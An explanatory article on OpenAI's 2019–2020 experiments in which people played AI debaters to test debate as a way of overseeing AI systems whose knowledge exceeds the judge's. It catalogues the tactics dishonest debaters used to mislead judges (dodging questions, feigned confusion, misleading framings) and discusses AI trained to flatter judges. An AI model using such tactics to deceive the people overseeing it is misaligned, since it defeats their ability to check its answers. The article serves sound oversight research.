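# OpenAI's human debate experiments of 2019 and 2020

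## Why test AI debate with people?

Debate is a proposed method for training AI systems. Two systems argue for rival answers to a question, and a judge who knows less about the question than they do picks the winner. In 2019 and 2020, a small team at OpenAI tested the method without any AI, using people as the debaters. The honest debater had to argue truthfully for the correct answer, while the dishonest debater argued for a worse answer and was free to mislead. Whenever dishonest debaters found a way to win, the team changed the rules and tried again. Several of the changes worked, but there was one problem the team couldn't solve.

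The problem that debate addresses also arises between people. Suppose a layperson hires a physicist to answer physics questions and pays according to how good the answers look. The layperson can't check the answers, so careful and careless ones look much the same. The physicist therefore has little reason to take care, and the layperson will get answers that look good but may be wrong. AI developers face the same problem when they train a system on human ratings. Training pushes the system towards whatever people rate highly, which is fine as long as people can tell good work from bad. Once the system knows more than its raters, they have the same trouble judging its answers as the layperson has judging the physicist's.

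### The 2018 proposal

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) suggested training AI systems by having two of them debate and rewarding the winner. Both systems see a question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which side gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum (one side's win is the other's loss), so neither side gains by letting the other's errors pass. The systems learn by playing the game many times, much as programs learn Go by playing against themselves. After training, the system can give its opening answer without a debate, and the hope is that it has learned to open with answers it could defend.

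The case for debate rests on the claim that, in the debate game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues did not claim to have shown this. They wrote that experiments were needed to find out whether it holds for a given kind of question and a given judge.

The running example is a debate about the best place to go on holiday. One system, Alice, answers Alaska, and the other, Bob, answers Bali. Bali is warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice replies that the judge can't go to Bali because their passport won't arrive in time. Now Alaska looks right, until Bob points out that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side has nothing useful left to say, so if Alice has no further reply that would change the judge's mind, Bob wins. A judge who had stopped the debate on first feeling sure would have stopped too early, without having thought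 of the passport.

This exchange leaves out some considerations, such as beaches, jet lag and the price of flights. Irving and colleagues picture all the possible arguments and replies as a huge branching tree, and a debate follows a single path through it. That path is informative because each side had every reason to pick its strongest line. If Alice chose the passport and lost, her other objections would presumably have lost too. Similarly, a novice can learn which of two Go professionals is stronger by watching one game and reading the score. OpenAI's blog post *AI safety via debate* (2018), which shares the paper's title, describes the hope that when the full reasoning is too large to show to a person, the debaters will narrow their disagreement to simpler and simpler points of fact until they reach one that the judge can decide directly.

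For debate to work, a single exposed flaw has to be enough to lose. In competitive debate, a side loses points for leaving an opponent's argument unanswered, and a side with five arguments can still win if one is refuted. In the 2018 game, the honest side can ignore four of the five and attack only the weakest. Irving and colleagues worried that judges would find this unnatural and might still believe a debater who had made one moving point and one misleading one.

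### How far debate reaches in theory

To study mathematically how much a weak judge could learn from strong debaters, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a fast computer program, H, that reads a debate and outputs yes or no. "Fast" here means that the program's running time grows polynomially, as a fixed power of the question's length, rather than exponentially.

With no debate, H can settle only the questions it can work out for itself. If one system may submit an answer together with supporting evidence, H can also settle questions whose answers are hard to find but quick to check, as with a completed sudoku. An opponent who may reply extends the range again. Alice now wins only if she has some statement that convinces H whatever Bob says next. Each extra turn adds a layer to the condition, so that for a question q she wins if

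there is an x₀ such that, for every x₁, there is an x₂ such that … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = yes,

where the even-numbered statements are Alice's and the odd-numbered ones Bob's. If the number of turns may grow polynomially with the length of the question, conditions of this form cover every problem in a class called PSPACE. That is the paper's main theorem: with perfect play and a fast judge, debate can answer any question in PSPACE.

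Three such classes matter for the history of the experiments.

- **PSPACE** contains the problems solvable with an amount of memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the input, however long the work takes. Think of someone with one notebook, an eraser and no deadline.
- **NEXP** contains the problems whose "yes" answers have proofs that may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. A proof of this kind can be far too long for anybody to read.
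- **MA** contains the problems whose "yes" answers have short proofs that a fast checker with access to randomness can verify. This is much closer to what a person with a few hours and a coin to toss could manage.

Every problem in MA is also in PSPACE, and every problem in PSPACE is also in NEXP.

Counting primes shows how a judge with limited ability can settle a very large question. Irving and colleagues use an enormous range of numbers, but the method is the same for a small one. There are six primes up to 16: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. Suppose Alice claims there are seven. The rules require her to say how many are in each half of the range, and because her total is wrong, at least one of those counts must be wrong too. Say she correctly gives four for the numbers 1 to 8, but gives three for 9 to 16, where there are only two. Bob points to the second half. Alice splits that half in turn,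 Bob points again, and after four rounds she is defending the claim that 15 is prime. The judge can reject that claim by dividing 15 by 3, without having counted any primes. If Alice had said six and split the total truthfully, Bob would have had no false count to point to. Doubling the range adds only one round, so thirty rounds are enough for a billion numbers.

Bob still needs to know which half contains the error. That is easy with sixteen numbers, but with an astronomically large range it may take an astronomically large computation. The theorem allows for this by giving both debaters unlimited computing power and limiting only the judge. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) still states the result for unbounded debaters and a polynomial-time judge. Irving and colleagues called their complexity arguments analogies only, and did not expect practical systems to reach all of PSPACE.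 In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano looked back on the human experiments in *Debate update* and described how expectations had changed. A later rule had raised debate's theoretical reach from PSPACE to NEXP, again for unlimited debaters, but for debaters with realistic limits they now trusted only conclusions in MA.

Debate came out of an attempt to understand a related training proposal called iterated amplification. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes iterated amplification as building a training signal for hard problems by combining solutions to easier ones. In the example from OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), a person splits the job of defending a computer network into considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two interact. Models trained on smaller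 tasks handle these parts.

### Why people stood in for the machines

The one full experiment in the 2018 paper involved no people. The judge was an image classifier trained to recognise handwritten digits from six pixels. When the six pixels were chosen at random, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. Two programs then took turns choosing the pixels, one to support the true digit and the other to support a false one. The honest program won 88.9% of the games when its opponent had to name its false digit at the start, but an average of 74.4% when its opponent could change digits during the game.

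Unlike a digit classifier, human judges have prejudices and can lose the thread of an argument. Irving and colleagues were particularly worried about belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion matches what the judge already believes. A year later, *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) described debate as an amplifier. A judge who is willing to correct a bias once someone points it out would reach better answers than before. A judge who enjoys hearing the bias confirmed would reward whichever debater flattered it, and training would then produce skilled flatterers. Irving and Askell guessed that debate works only when judges are above some threshold of ability, but they said this was only intuition and that they did not know whether people are above it.

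The obvious test was to have two AI systems debate in front of a person, but nobody could run it in 2019 because, according to Irving and Askell, debating in natural language was well beyond the systems of the day. Amanda Askell had said at EA Global, an effective altruism conference, in London in 2018 that OpenAI lacked the language models and was using humans as a proxy. Irving and Askell therefore proposed replacing the machines with people and studying the human half of the problem first. Designers of computer interfaces have long used a similar method, called "Wizard of Oz", in which a hidden person plays the part of a machine that does not exist yet, though in the debate experiments the people would not be hidden. Beth Barnes, one of the researchers who went on to run the experiments, later told the interviewer Daniel Filan that the work involved having humans "basically pretend to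 be the models".

Using people in place of AI debaters changes what the experiment measures. A future AI might reason better than its judge, but a human debater can't be relied on to do so. OpenAI could only give the debaters information or expertise that the judge lacked, and use this advantage in knowledge as a substitute for better reasoning.

Irving and Askell pose the question for such experiments: "For a given task and judge, is the winning debate strategy honest?" To answer it, an experimenter has to find or train good liars. Honest players might beat a random selection of liars simply because most people lie badly, and practised liars might then overturn the result. Even with good liars, a better lie may exist that nobody has thought of. The experimenter also has to instruct one player to lie. In the proposed AI game, each side picks its own answer, and both may tell the truth. If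 people played that way, both might tell the truth out of habit, whatever the incentives, and the debate would not show whether lying wins.

The choice of questions turned out to be just as awkward. Irving and Askell listed nine things to look for in a task:

1. The experimenters know the true answer, or they cannot score the result.
2. A false answer is plausible, since otherwise honesty wins for uninteresting reasons.
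3. The debaters know more than the judge.
4. A complete argument for the answer is too long to fit in the debate. If one side can write out a full proof, there is no need for an opponent.
5. The judge can check some facts. Two people who have seen a coin land cannot usefully debate the result before someone who never gets to see it.
6. Nothing gives the liar away that would not also give away an AI, such as a tone of voice or a pause to make something up.
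7. There are enough questions, judges and debaters for meaningful statistics.
8. Optionally, the task involves a known human bias.
9. Ideally, it resembles something people would want an AI to do.

These requirements conflict. The first two call for questions that are neither too hard nor too easy. Realistic questions require experts, who are scarce and expensive. Experts are also trained mostly to get things right, so they may be bad at lying. The team later settled on physics puzzles as a compromise.

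### Three pilots

In the earliest human trials, two debaters looked at a photograph of a cat or a dog while the judge looked at a blank screen. The debaters could say whatever they liked and draw rectangles to show the judge where things were. Each could also reveal one pixel, which was the only information guaranteed to be true. In a typical exchange, Alice says truthfully that a small rectangle contains a cat's green eye. Bob, who has to defend "dog", says it is a blade of grass. Alice answers that grass would continue above or below the rectangle, and Bob must either make up something else or concede. The one-pixel limit is less restrictive than it sounds because Alice can state the colour of any number of pixels, and if Bob doesn't reveal his own pixel to challenge her, he in effect concedes that she is right about them.

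The honest player usually won, but this result is hard to interpret because the judge had an easy way to catch the liar without weighing any arguments. A judge could give each player fifteen seconds to name as many details of the picture as possible, which is much easier for someone looking at a real dog than for someone inventing a cat. To be fair to the liar, OpenAI usually limited how fast the judge could ask for information, but an AI might be able to invent a consistent cat instantly, which would remove the honest player's advantage. The game also suits debate unusually well, since so many disputes about a picture come down to the colour of a spot, which can be settled by revealing a pixel. Revealing the pixel doesn't help if both players agree that the spot is dark but one calls it a nose and the other a patch of fur.

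The next trials used experts and went less smoothly. In the first that Irving and Askell describe, two people who knew theoretical computer science debated whether P and BPP are probably equal. P is the class of problems that a fast program can solve without randomness, and BPP is the class that a fast program can solve with a small chance of error if it can toss coins. The debaters could point to a snippet of a mathematical definition on Wikipedia, but not to any page that answered the question. To keep tone of voice and facial expressions from giving the liar away, they wrote out a complete transcript with very little input from the layperson in the room, then showed it to several other lay judges. Even the layperson who had been present picked the liar, after misunderstanding the question. The misunderstanding would have been easy to correct, but the honest debater didn't know about it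 because the precaution had limited communication with the judge.

For the second expert debate, the researchers let the judge interrupt. The question was how fast quantum computers can solve boolean satisfiability (SAT), the problem of deciding whether any setting of a circuit's inputs makes its output true, where the circuit is built from "and", "or" and "not" gates. Blue, the honest debater, said that the time needed almost certainly grows exponentially with the number of inputs, N. Red, the liar, said that a known quantum method, Shor's algorithm, solves SAT in roughly N² steps. Shor's algorithm is real, but it is used to factor numbers. Each debater could quote one sentence from Wikipedia, and every other statement could be false.

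The transcript wanders at first. The judge asks what the terms mean, Red warns that everyday intuitions fail in quantum mechanics, and Blue at one point admits to not having worked through the calculation. Eventually the judge says much of this is over their head and asks for a piece of evidence or a simple claim to focus on. Blue then presses Red to specify one step of the supposed algorithm exactly. Red says the step takes a certain amount from one "amplitude" and adds the same amount to another. Blue uses the Wikipedia quotation to show that the probabilities of all outcomes must sum to one. Probabilities are the squares of amplitudes, so Red's step breaks this rule. Red replies that a later measurement corrects the problem, and Blue answers that the laws of physics must also hold before the measurement. The debate then reaches its length limit.

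All the judges, including those who only read the transcript, correctly identified Blue as the truthful debater. Roughly as the theory promised, the debate had reduced a dispute that a layperson could not hope to settle to one about whether some squares add up to one. However, the judge's interruptions did much to narrow the dispute, and they may also have let back in cues to who was lying. Irving and Askell conceded that their check against such cues was "far from perfect". The question also has no proven answer, so "correct" here meant what both debaters privately believed.

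Irving and Askell wrote that the transcripts were not "intended to be taken as real data". Askell had said in London that people seemed to update in the right direction but that "we don't really have enough data to say for sure". Getting the data would take people who knew how to run experiments on human judgement, and most AI researchers did not. When the paper came out in February 2019, OpenAI's announcement, *AI safety needs social scientists* (2019), advertised full-time jobs for social scientists to do the work.

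## How were the experiments run?

OpenAI ran the experiments in two stages. In the second half of 2019, its "Reflection-Humans" team held debates between people and wrote the first sets of rules. The team's main researchers were Beth Barnes, Paul Christiano, Long Ouyang and Geoffrey Irving. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe the goal as finding a way for people to get correct and helpful answers from experts without being experts themselves. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano continued the work with new helpers. According to Barnes and Christiano, William Saunders built a web interface for the debates, Joe Collman helped develop the rules, and four others debated often and helped think through what was going wrong. Contractors took part in both years.

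The researchers changed their approach during both stages. Barnes told Filan (2021) that "experiments" was "a slightly strong word" for the work, which mostly consisted of having people play the game strategically, seeing what happened and changing the rules to favour honesty. The basic set-up was always two informed debaters and a less informed judge.

Debate suited this way of working because it needs only two debaters and a judge. A debate follows just one path through the argument. In iterated amplification, each person handles one piece of a problem without seeing the rest, so Barnes estimated that acting out a problem split into thirty pieces would take thirty people.

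### From crowd workers to a 90% target

The first design looked like an ordinary psychology study. Debaters took turns writing free-text statements of up to 350 characters, or about three or four sentences. The team planned to show the transcripts to many workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and compare their accuracy with two baselines. The easier baseline was judges' accuracy before they had read anything. The harder one was their accuracy after reading a single explanation, which might argue for either the correct answer or an incorrect one. If debate couldn't beat the harder baseline, judges would do as well reading one expert's explanation without a rebuttal.

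The team gave up this design because Mechanical Turk workers tried to finish as fast as possible, and it was hard to get good data from them even after screening for smart workers. The researchers also suspected that judges needed to be able to talk to the debaters. They switched to better judges who could do so. The debates still didn't work reliably, even when very smart and motivated judges spent about an hour on them, so careless judging could not be the whole explanation.

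The problem seemed to be the debates themselves. The dishonest debater often managed to change the subject, although in theory an honest debater can always steer the debate to the flaw in the dishonest argument. Barnes and colleagues concluded that they needed a format in which honesty had a "fundamental, systematic advantage", and a statistical comparison was a poor way to look for one. If judges were right 50% of the time unaided, 55% of the time after one explanation and 65% of the time after a debate, the improvement would be statistically convincing with enough judges. But the dishonest side would still win about a third of the debates, and might win more with practice.

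The team wanted a debate format in which judges identified the correct answer more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide. Experimenters and participants also had to feel that dishonest answers were at a fundamental disadvantage. That second condition is a matter of opinion, but the 90% target let the team reject bad formats quickly. A few debates were enough to show that a format fell far short, so the team could try another without collecting hundreds of judgments.

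By the end of 2019, the team was also instructing judges to assume that both debaters were trying their best to persuade and that exactly one was trying to be helpful and truthful. Judges were to rule against a debater if they found compelling evidence that the debater had lied or misled, and could accept as true anything both debaters agreed on. Their job was therefore closer to catching a lie than to weighing two cases, and Barnes and colleagues thought that weighing cases could be much harder. Barnes later told Filan that the team had basically assumed judges would follow the instructions as written, and had not thought much about debaters who might talk judges out of doing so.

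By the last quarter of 2019, the researchers had mostly stopped using outside judges and debaters, because the debate formats still had failures that were easy to find and the researchers could find them faster among themselves. In one debate about which of two pipes squirts water further, Barnes argued both sides.

The team now repeatedly ran debates and checked whether the honest side was winning. When it wasn't, the researchers tried to state the problem precisely, with examples from the debates or a mathematical description. They then designed a new rule to deal with it, checked that the rule didn't create an obvious new problem, made it simple enough for people to use, and ran more debates. For example, when dishonest debaters kept dodging questions, the team introduced recursion, which means making one disputed claim the whole subject of the next round.

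If a format started to work reliably, Barnes and colleagues planned to test it harder, with more debates, more difficult questions, outsiders trying to break it and perhaps a cash bounty for anyone who did. They expected one of two results. The good result was a format that held up against the hardest questions and the most devious liars they could find, though they wrote that they might still not know whether it would hold up against debaters more skilful than any human. The bad result was a clear problem that no rule could fix, at least for some kinds of question, or a question on which a dishonest strategy reliably won. This would also be worth knowing, because it would suggest that people could not reliably judge the work of AI systems with superhuman expertise.

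### Choosing the questions

One of the two main kinds of question the team tried was a reading task, in which the debaters could see a whole text and the judge could see only limited quotations from it. Barnes and colleagues mention this task in a single sentence and give no results for it, and Barnes and Christiano's update of December 2020 does not mention it. How well people debated about texts in these experiments is therefore unknown.

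Barnes and colleagues chose physics partly because its concepts are unfamiliar and confusing to the judge. Someone who has never studied physics may not understand the debaters' terms, and can't easily tell a sound use of "pressure" or "displacement" from a misleading one. This is a different disadvantage from not having read a story, where the judge lacks facts but can usually understand a quotation. Physics made the task harder, but the team thought debate would have to cope with such concepts sooner or later.

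The questions came from *Thinking Physics* (1979), Lewis Epstein's book of puzzles on topics from mechanics to relativity. Most are multiple-choice and need careful thought but little calculation. Epstein writes in the introduction that he chose most of the questions because the physics seems "contrary to casual surmise". This gives the dishonest debater a plausible wrong answer to defend. The book also explains each answer, so the experimenters did not have to rely only on their own judgment.

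Even so, only some of the puzzles were suitable. The team wanted a question to have six properties:

1. Smart, attentive judges often get it wrong, while the debaters reliably get it right.
2. The experimenters understand it fairly well, so that they can follow which claims in a debate are false and how the parts of each argument support one another.
3. No simple argument settles it. Some hard questions need just one insight, but the team wanted questions that draw on several strands of reasoning.
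4. It needs little formal mathematics. The researchers were fairly confident that debate would work there and wanted to study fuzzier reasoning.
5. The debaters know the answer because they understand the problem, and not just because they have seen what happens.
6. For anyone who understands the problem, one answer is clearly right.

It is hard to find a question that baffles smart judges but is clear to the experimenters, though the experimenters had time to read up on the answer and discuss it, and the judges did not. Unlike the criteria that Irving and Askell had drawn up earlier in 2019, the list does not require questions to resemble something people would want an AI to do. The researchers were looking for "the easiest thing that should work but doesn't". If debate fails on a short puzzle that the debaters understand completely, the cause is easier to find than if it fails on a question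 about economic policy.

One question was about the surprising behavior of slinkies, the toy springs that can walk down stairs. Videos proved what happened in the case the team had chosen, but neither the debaters nor the experimenters could easily find a convincing explanation of why. An honest debater could say only that the answer was right because people had filmed it. This argument gave the judge no smaller claims to check, so a loss would have revealed little about the debate rules. Barnes and colleagues did not expect debate to work when a debater's whole case was evidence without an explanation, and they avoided such questions from then on.

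Several other promising questions turned out to have no single clear answer. The team often discovered this while preparing the dishonest side's case, when the supposedly wrong answer began to look reasonable. The question had left out a detail, and the answer depended on what one assumed about it. The researchers hoped they could often fix such questions by changing the set-up.

### The ice question

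In one of the team's examples, an ice cube with a large air bubble inside it floats in water, and the question is whether the water level falls, rises or stays the same when the ice melts. The correct answer is that it stays the same. Barnes told Filan that a version with icebergs was "deceptively tricky".

A floating object sinks until the water it pushes aside weighs as much as the object does. The volume of this water is called the object's displacement. An ordinary ice cube that weighs 90 grams must push aside 90 grams of water, which is 90 millilitres. Ice is less dense than water, so the cube has a volume of about 98 millilitres, and the extra 8 stick out above the surface. When the cube melts, it becomes 90 millilitres of water and exactly fills the space its submerged part had occupied, so the water level does not change. The University of Illinois' *Ice Cube Floating in a Glass of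 Water* (2007) gives the same explanation but adds a small correction, which is that melting ice cools the water around it and makes that water shrink slightly. Epstein avoids this complication by making the water ice-cold from the start.

If the cube has a 20-millilitre air bubble inside it, it still weighs 90 grams, because air weighs almost nothing, and it still pushes aside 90 millilitres of water. The cube is now bigger, so about 28 millilitres stick out instead of 8. When it melts, the air escapes and leaves 90 grams of water, which fill 90 millilitres, so the final level is the same as it would be without the bubble.

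The level doesn't change halfway through the melting either. Suppose the bubble lies entirely below the waterline, so that the submerged 90 millilitres consist of 70 of ice and 20 of air. The melting then opens a hole in the side of the ice, under water and level with the top of the bubble, so the air escapes upwards and water fills the hollow. The ice still weighs 90 grams but no longer has the trapped air to help it float, so it sinks until 90 millilitres of ice are under water. The total displacement is the same as before, though it's easy to lose track of what it includes, which is the ice and its bubble before the air escapes and the ice alone afterwards.

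Insight Press' version of the puzzle, "Three Bergs", has three icebergs floating in three bathtubs, each full to the brim. Iceberg A contains an air bubble, iceberg W contains a pocket of unfrozen water, and iceberg S contains a railway spike. Tubs A and W stay full when the ice melts. In W, the liquid pocket was already part of the floating weight, so it displaced the same volume before the melting as it takes up afterward.

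The level in S goes down. Suppose the spike weighs 79 grams. While it is frozen into the ice, the iceberg displaces an extra 79 millilitres of water. Iron is nearly eight times as dense as water, so once the spike is lying on the bottom of the tub, it displaces only about 10 millilitres. The level falls by the same amount as if about 69 millilitres of water had been removed.

Epstein explains the answer to the air bubble case without numbers. He imagines sliding the bubble to the top of the iceberg, which changes neither the iceberg's weight nor the amount of water it displaces. Pricking the bubble then leaves an ordinary iceberg with a dent in it, and as in the earlier case, the water level stays the same when it melts.

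In the Physics Forums thread *Icebergs in Baths*, neorich, a reader of the book, accepted the answers for the water pocket and the spike but thought the water level in the air-bubble tub should fall. The reader argued that air has weight, so the bubble must push the iceberg slightly deeper, and that when the ice melts, the air floats away and its weight no longer raises the water level.

Each step sounds reasonable, and the mistake is hard to see. The bubble adds a little weight, but it also makes the iceberg bigger, so the iceberg pushes aside more of the air around it. That air supports the iceberg slightly, just as water does, and the extra support exactly cancels the weight of the air in the bubble. The people who replied to neorich explained that trapped air makes no difference as long as it is as dense as the air outside. If the bubble held highly compressed air, neorich would have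 been right. Another participant started typing an argument that the level in the spike's tub should not change either, and spotted the error partway through.

The people in that thread weren't trying to deceive anyone. But a dishonest debater who knows the physics can deliberately choose the most confusing of these mistakes and defend it against objections, and the judge has only a few minutes to decide.

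### Judges and liars in 2020

In 2020 the team again used outside judges. It recruited some through Positly, a service that finds participants for online studies, and their judgments were poor. Barnes and Christiano attributed this at least partly to inattention and weak critical reasoning. A bad verdict from such a judge is weak evidence about the debate rules, because no rules can help someone who isn't reading carefully.

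The team therefore wrote a short screening test, with questions on attentiveness and critical reasoning and a quiz of physics problems much easier than the ones in the debates. To become a judge, a person had to answer all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one of the easy physics problems wrong. The second requirement was meant to exclude people who might know enough physics to solve the debate question on their own.

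By August 2020, the team was selecting judges through Mechanical Turk and giving each five minutes to judge the final round of a debate. The 2019 target had been ten minutes, but that covered reading the whole debate. Under the newer rules, judges had less to decide because the final round was supposed to focus on one narrow claim.

The researchers also added a person called the question-definer, so that debaters would not spend their time arguing over what a question meant. Even a long explanation of a puzzle can leave something unclear, so debaters could ask the question-definer about the wording, and the answers were final. In the ice puzzle, for instance, a debater could ask whether the air in the bubble is under pressure.

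To keep the question-definer from influencing the result, the researchers showed them only the debaters' questions about the wording, not the debate or the book's answer. The question-definer could read other puzzles from the same set to learn what simplifications the author usually made. They were also supposed to know no more physics than a judge, which presumably made it harder for them to work out the solution and hint at it while explaining the question.

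The remaining difficulty was finding good enough liars, a problem Irving and Askell had warned about in 2019. The team had done most of its testing internally that year. On 19 August 2020, Barnes published a call for outsiders to play the dishonest debater and try to beat OpenAI's trained honest debaters. By then the questions were mostly harder puzzles from the first few sections of the book, plus some probability puzzles and paradoxes.

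The call was for people who were good at physics and "very good at argumentation and deception", and who believed that some dishonest strategy ought to win. They were to be ruthless in the debates but cooperative in working out fair rules for the test. Barnes also gave the volunteers a specific claim to disprove. The team expected the person who started with the better answer to win, provided that they understood why it was better and had practised the honest debater's strategy a bit.

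OpenAI was also looking for more people to argue the honest side. It offered them $30 an hour and ideally wanted at least five hours a week for two months or more. The notice promised no pay for the dishonest role, although Barnes asked to hear from anyone who would take part only for pay or prizes. Honest debaters needed training because someone can understand why the water level stays the same and still be unable to show a confused judge where a clever opponent's argument goes wrong.

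The team planned to start with a small pilot because Barnes expected the first volunteers to find flaws in the experiment's rules before they found any in debate itself. If the honest side kept winning after those flaws were fixed, the team would recruit more people or offer prizes for dishonest wins. Four months later, Barnes and Christiano described the weaknesses that the year's debates had exposed, but did not report how many people had volunteered or how often the dishonest side had won.

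## How did dishonest debaters win free-text debates, and what did structured rounds change?

In the free-text debates of 2019, dishonest debaters often won with a wrong answer by steering the discussion away from the weak part of their case. If dishonest debaters expect a single flaw to decide the whole debate, they have to avoid every claim that looks clearly false on close inspection, which makes a wrong answer much harder to defend. Barnes and colleagues described several tactics that let dishonest debaters avoid this constraint.

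### Dodging the question

The simplest tactic was to ignore a question. Free-text debates didn't require debaters to answer each other, so if the honest debater asked about one step of an argument, the dishonest debater could use the next 350 characters to write about something else. The honest debater then had to use another turn to repeat the question, or respond to the new point and let the question drop. Judges found it hard to keep track of which questions and objections the debaters had dealt with, so they often didn't penalize a dishonest debater for ignoring one.

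Dishonest debaters could also pretend not to understand a question, or complain that it was too vague to answer. This was harder for a judge to penalise because questions about physics often are vague, and an honest debater might make the same complaint. Barnes described to Filan a related trick, in which the dishonest debater responds to criticism of the real flaw by pretending it was about something else, or by insisting that the mistake is in the honest debater's argument.

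Barnes and colleagues published a short exchange that combines several of these tactics. It comes from a debate about the icebergs in the bathtubs, where iceberg A contains an air bubble and iceberg W contains a pocket of unfrozen water. The honest debater has just got the opponent to agree to something. The honest debater then asks whether, if the ice froze unevenly, the water level will still be the same after it melts, however its density varies from place to place.

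The true answer is yes, because only the iceberg's total weight matters, not where its heavier and lighter parts are. An air bubble is an extreme case of uneven density, a region that weighs almost nothing, so anyone who says yes has more or less admitted that the bubble makes no difference either. Saying no is also risky, because it is a definite, false claim about a simple case.

The dishonest debater instead asked what "the density varying" meant and whether the iceberg's overall density was supposed to stay constant. They then asked why the honest debater had given the same answer for A and W when the two icebergs have different densities. Barnes and colleagues explain that the dishonest debater was pretending to be confused to stall, and added the new question to try to take control of the debate.

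None of this looks evasive to someone who doesn't know the physics. Asking about the overall density is reasonable, even though the water level stays the same either way. The new question also sounds fair, and it makes density seem relevant to the judge. The honest debater has a good answer, which is that an iceberg's weight determines how much water it displaces, while its density affects how much of it sticks out above the surface. But giving that answer takes a turn, and the original question remains unanswered.

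Many of the debates never narrowed to a specific disagreement. The debaters repeated slightly different versions of their most persuasive point. This left the judge to decide which story sounded better, and the wrong answers to these puzzles tend to sound good.

### Why careful reading isn't enough

When Filan suggested that the trouble was human comprehension, Barnes replied that it was "a bit more fundamental than that". A sharper judge might have noticed that the dishonest debater never answered the question about uneven ice, but careful reading isn't always enough. If two physicists are discussing a problem you don't understand at all, and each says that the other's argument contains a mistake, you can follow every sentence and still not know which alleged mistake to ask about.

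This would explain why even the team's smart, motivated judges had been unreliable. They didn't know enough to tell where to look.

A judge who chooses what to examine therefore has to guess each time the argument divides. In the earlier example of the primes up to 16, a judge who picked a half at random in each of the four rounds would have a one in sixteen chance of reaching Alice's false claim about 15.

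Barnes pointed out that when one debater has made a mistake and each accuses the other, both know which accusation is true. Both also know that pursuing one line of argument will eventually expose a lie. The quantum computing pilot had already worked somewhat like this, since Blue, the honest debater, chose which step to press once the judge had asked for something simple. A better format would have to use the debaters' knowledge every time, without relying on a judge to ask for help or on a dishonest debater to cooperate.

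### Who sets the framework

Besides the problem of evasion, Barnes and colleagues noticed that one debater could gain control of how everyone approached the question. A dishonest debater would break the problem down in the wrong way, then make claims that were each true but led to a false answer within that framework.

The ice cube with the 20-millilitre air bubble can illustrate this. Suppose the dishonest debater wants to show that the water level falls, and proposes to compare the cube's size before and after it melts. The ice and the bubble together take up about 118 millilitres and the meltwater takes up 90, so the cube has lost 28. These figures are true, and they seem to imply that the level must fall. The comparison is wrong because the missing 28 millilitres were above the surface, where they weren't displacing any water.

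An honest debater who checks these claims one by one won't find a false one, so they have to persuade the judge that the whole approach is wrong, when the judge may already be used to thinking about the problem that way. Barnes and colleagues had the impression that honesty did worse when the dishonest debater had made a compelling case and the honest debater could only attack it, and better when the honest debater was building a case. They give no count of debates to support this.

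The team had two other, more speculative worries. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, was concerned that attacking an argument might be easier or harder than defending one. This is a familiar problem in policy debate, a form of competitive debate popular in American schools. If attacking is easier, a debater who only attacks could win whichever answer is true, while if defending is easier, a debater with a polished but false case has the advantage.

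The other worry was that speaking order could decide a debate regardless of which side was right. In the game that Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, the two sides take turns. The first speaker can set the framework before the opponent has said anything, and the last speaker can raise an objection that nobody has time to answer.

The team therefore wanted a symmetrical format. Both debaters would write their arguments at the same time, without seeing each other's, and then write their objections to each other's arguments in the same way. A dishonest debater could still propose a misleading framework, but the judge would see the honest debater's approach next to it. Neither debater could win by only attacking, because each had to present a case that the other could attack.

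Barnes and Christiano mention a version of free-text debate in which an explainer presents an argument, a questioner asks about parts of it, and then the two debaters swap roles. Swapping gives the honest debater a fair chance to ask the right question, but it doesn't make the opponent answer. They still thought that dishonest debaters had many ways to cause trouble in free-text debates, including drawing attention away from their weak points and deliberately misinterpreting the other side.

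### The rules of early 2020

Barnes and colleagues considered several ways to hold the dishonest debater to a clear position, including formal styles of argument and making debaters commit to claims in advance. As of their February 2020 write-up, the rules they thought most promising combined the symmetrical format with recursion.

At the start of each round, one debater is defending a claim and the other is defending an objection to it. The round then goes as follows:

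1. Both debaters write an argument at the same time, made up of two to four claims that support their position. The position and the supporting claims together can't exceed 250 characters.
2. Both debaters then object to the other's argument, again at the same time. They can make as many objections as fit into another 250 characters. An objection can be to a particular claim or to the overall structure of the argument.
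3. Each debater concedes or challenges each objection to their own argument. If they concede it, it becomes part of the argument. If they challenge it, they are accepting that the entire debate may depend on whether that objection is right.
4. One of the challenged objections becomes the subject of a new round. One debater defends the claim, the other defends the objection, and whoever wins the new round wins the debate.

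The debate ends when no challenged objections remain or when it reaches its depth limit, a maximum number of rounds. At the limit, debaters can still object to each other's arguments, but they can no longer challenge an objection to start another round. The judge then decides whether the claim is more accurate and helpful with the objection attached than on its own. The judge receives a transcript of every round but should focus on the last one and use the earlier ones mainly to understand its claims.

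The character limit leaves a debater who makes four supporting claims an average of 50 characters, or about eight English words, for each claim and for the position the claims support. To save space, debaters could number a piece of text and later refer to it by number, and the judge could trust that the number stood for exactly that text. Debaters could also use part of a round to cross-examine the opponent instead of making an argument.

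These rules make it much harder to avoid a question. Suppose the honest debater in the iceberg exchange had made the supporting claim that the water level stays the same however unevenly the ice has frozen. If the dishonest debater objected, the honest debater could challenge the objection, and the whole next round might be about the uneven ice. If the dishonest debater didn't object, or only pretended to be confused, the judge could take the claim as true.

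The rules also let debaters attack a misleading framework. In the ice cube example, the honest debater could accept that the cube takes up 118 millilitres and the meltwater 90, but object that these are the wrong volumes to compare. If the dishonest debater challenged that objection, the next round could be about the comparison. Later in 2020, the team decided that misleading implications needed their own rule.

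The February write-up left open who should choose the objection for the next round. As a temporary measure, the researchers let the dishonest debater choose, to make the test conservative. With perfect debaters and a good judge, the choice shouldn't matter, because an honest debater who raises only sound objections and challenges only unsound ones is right in every dispute the opponent can pick.

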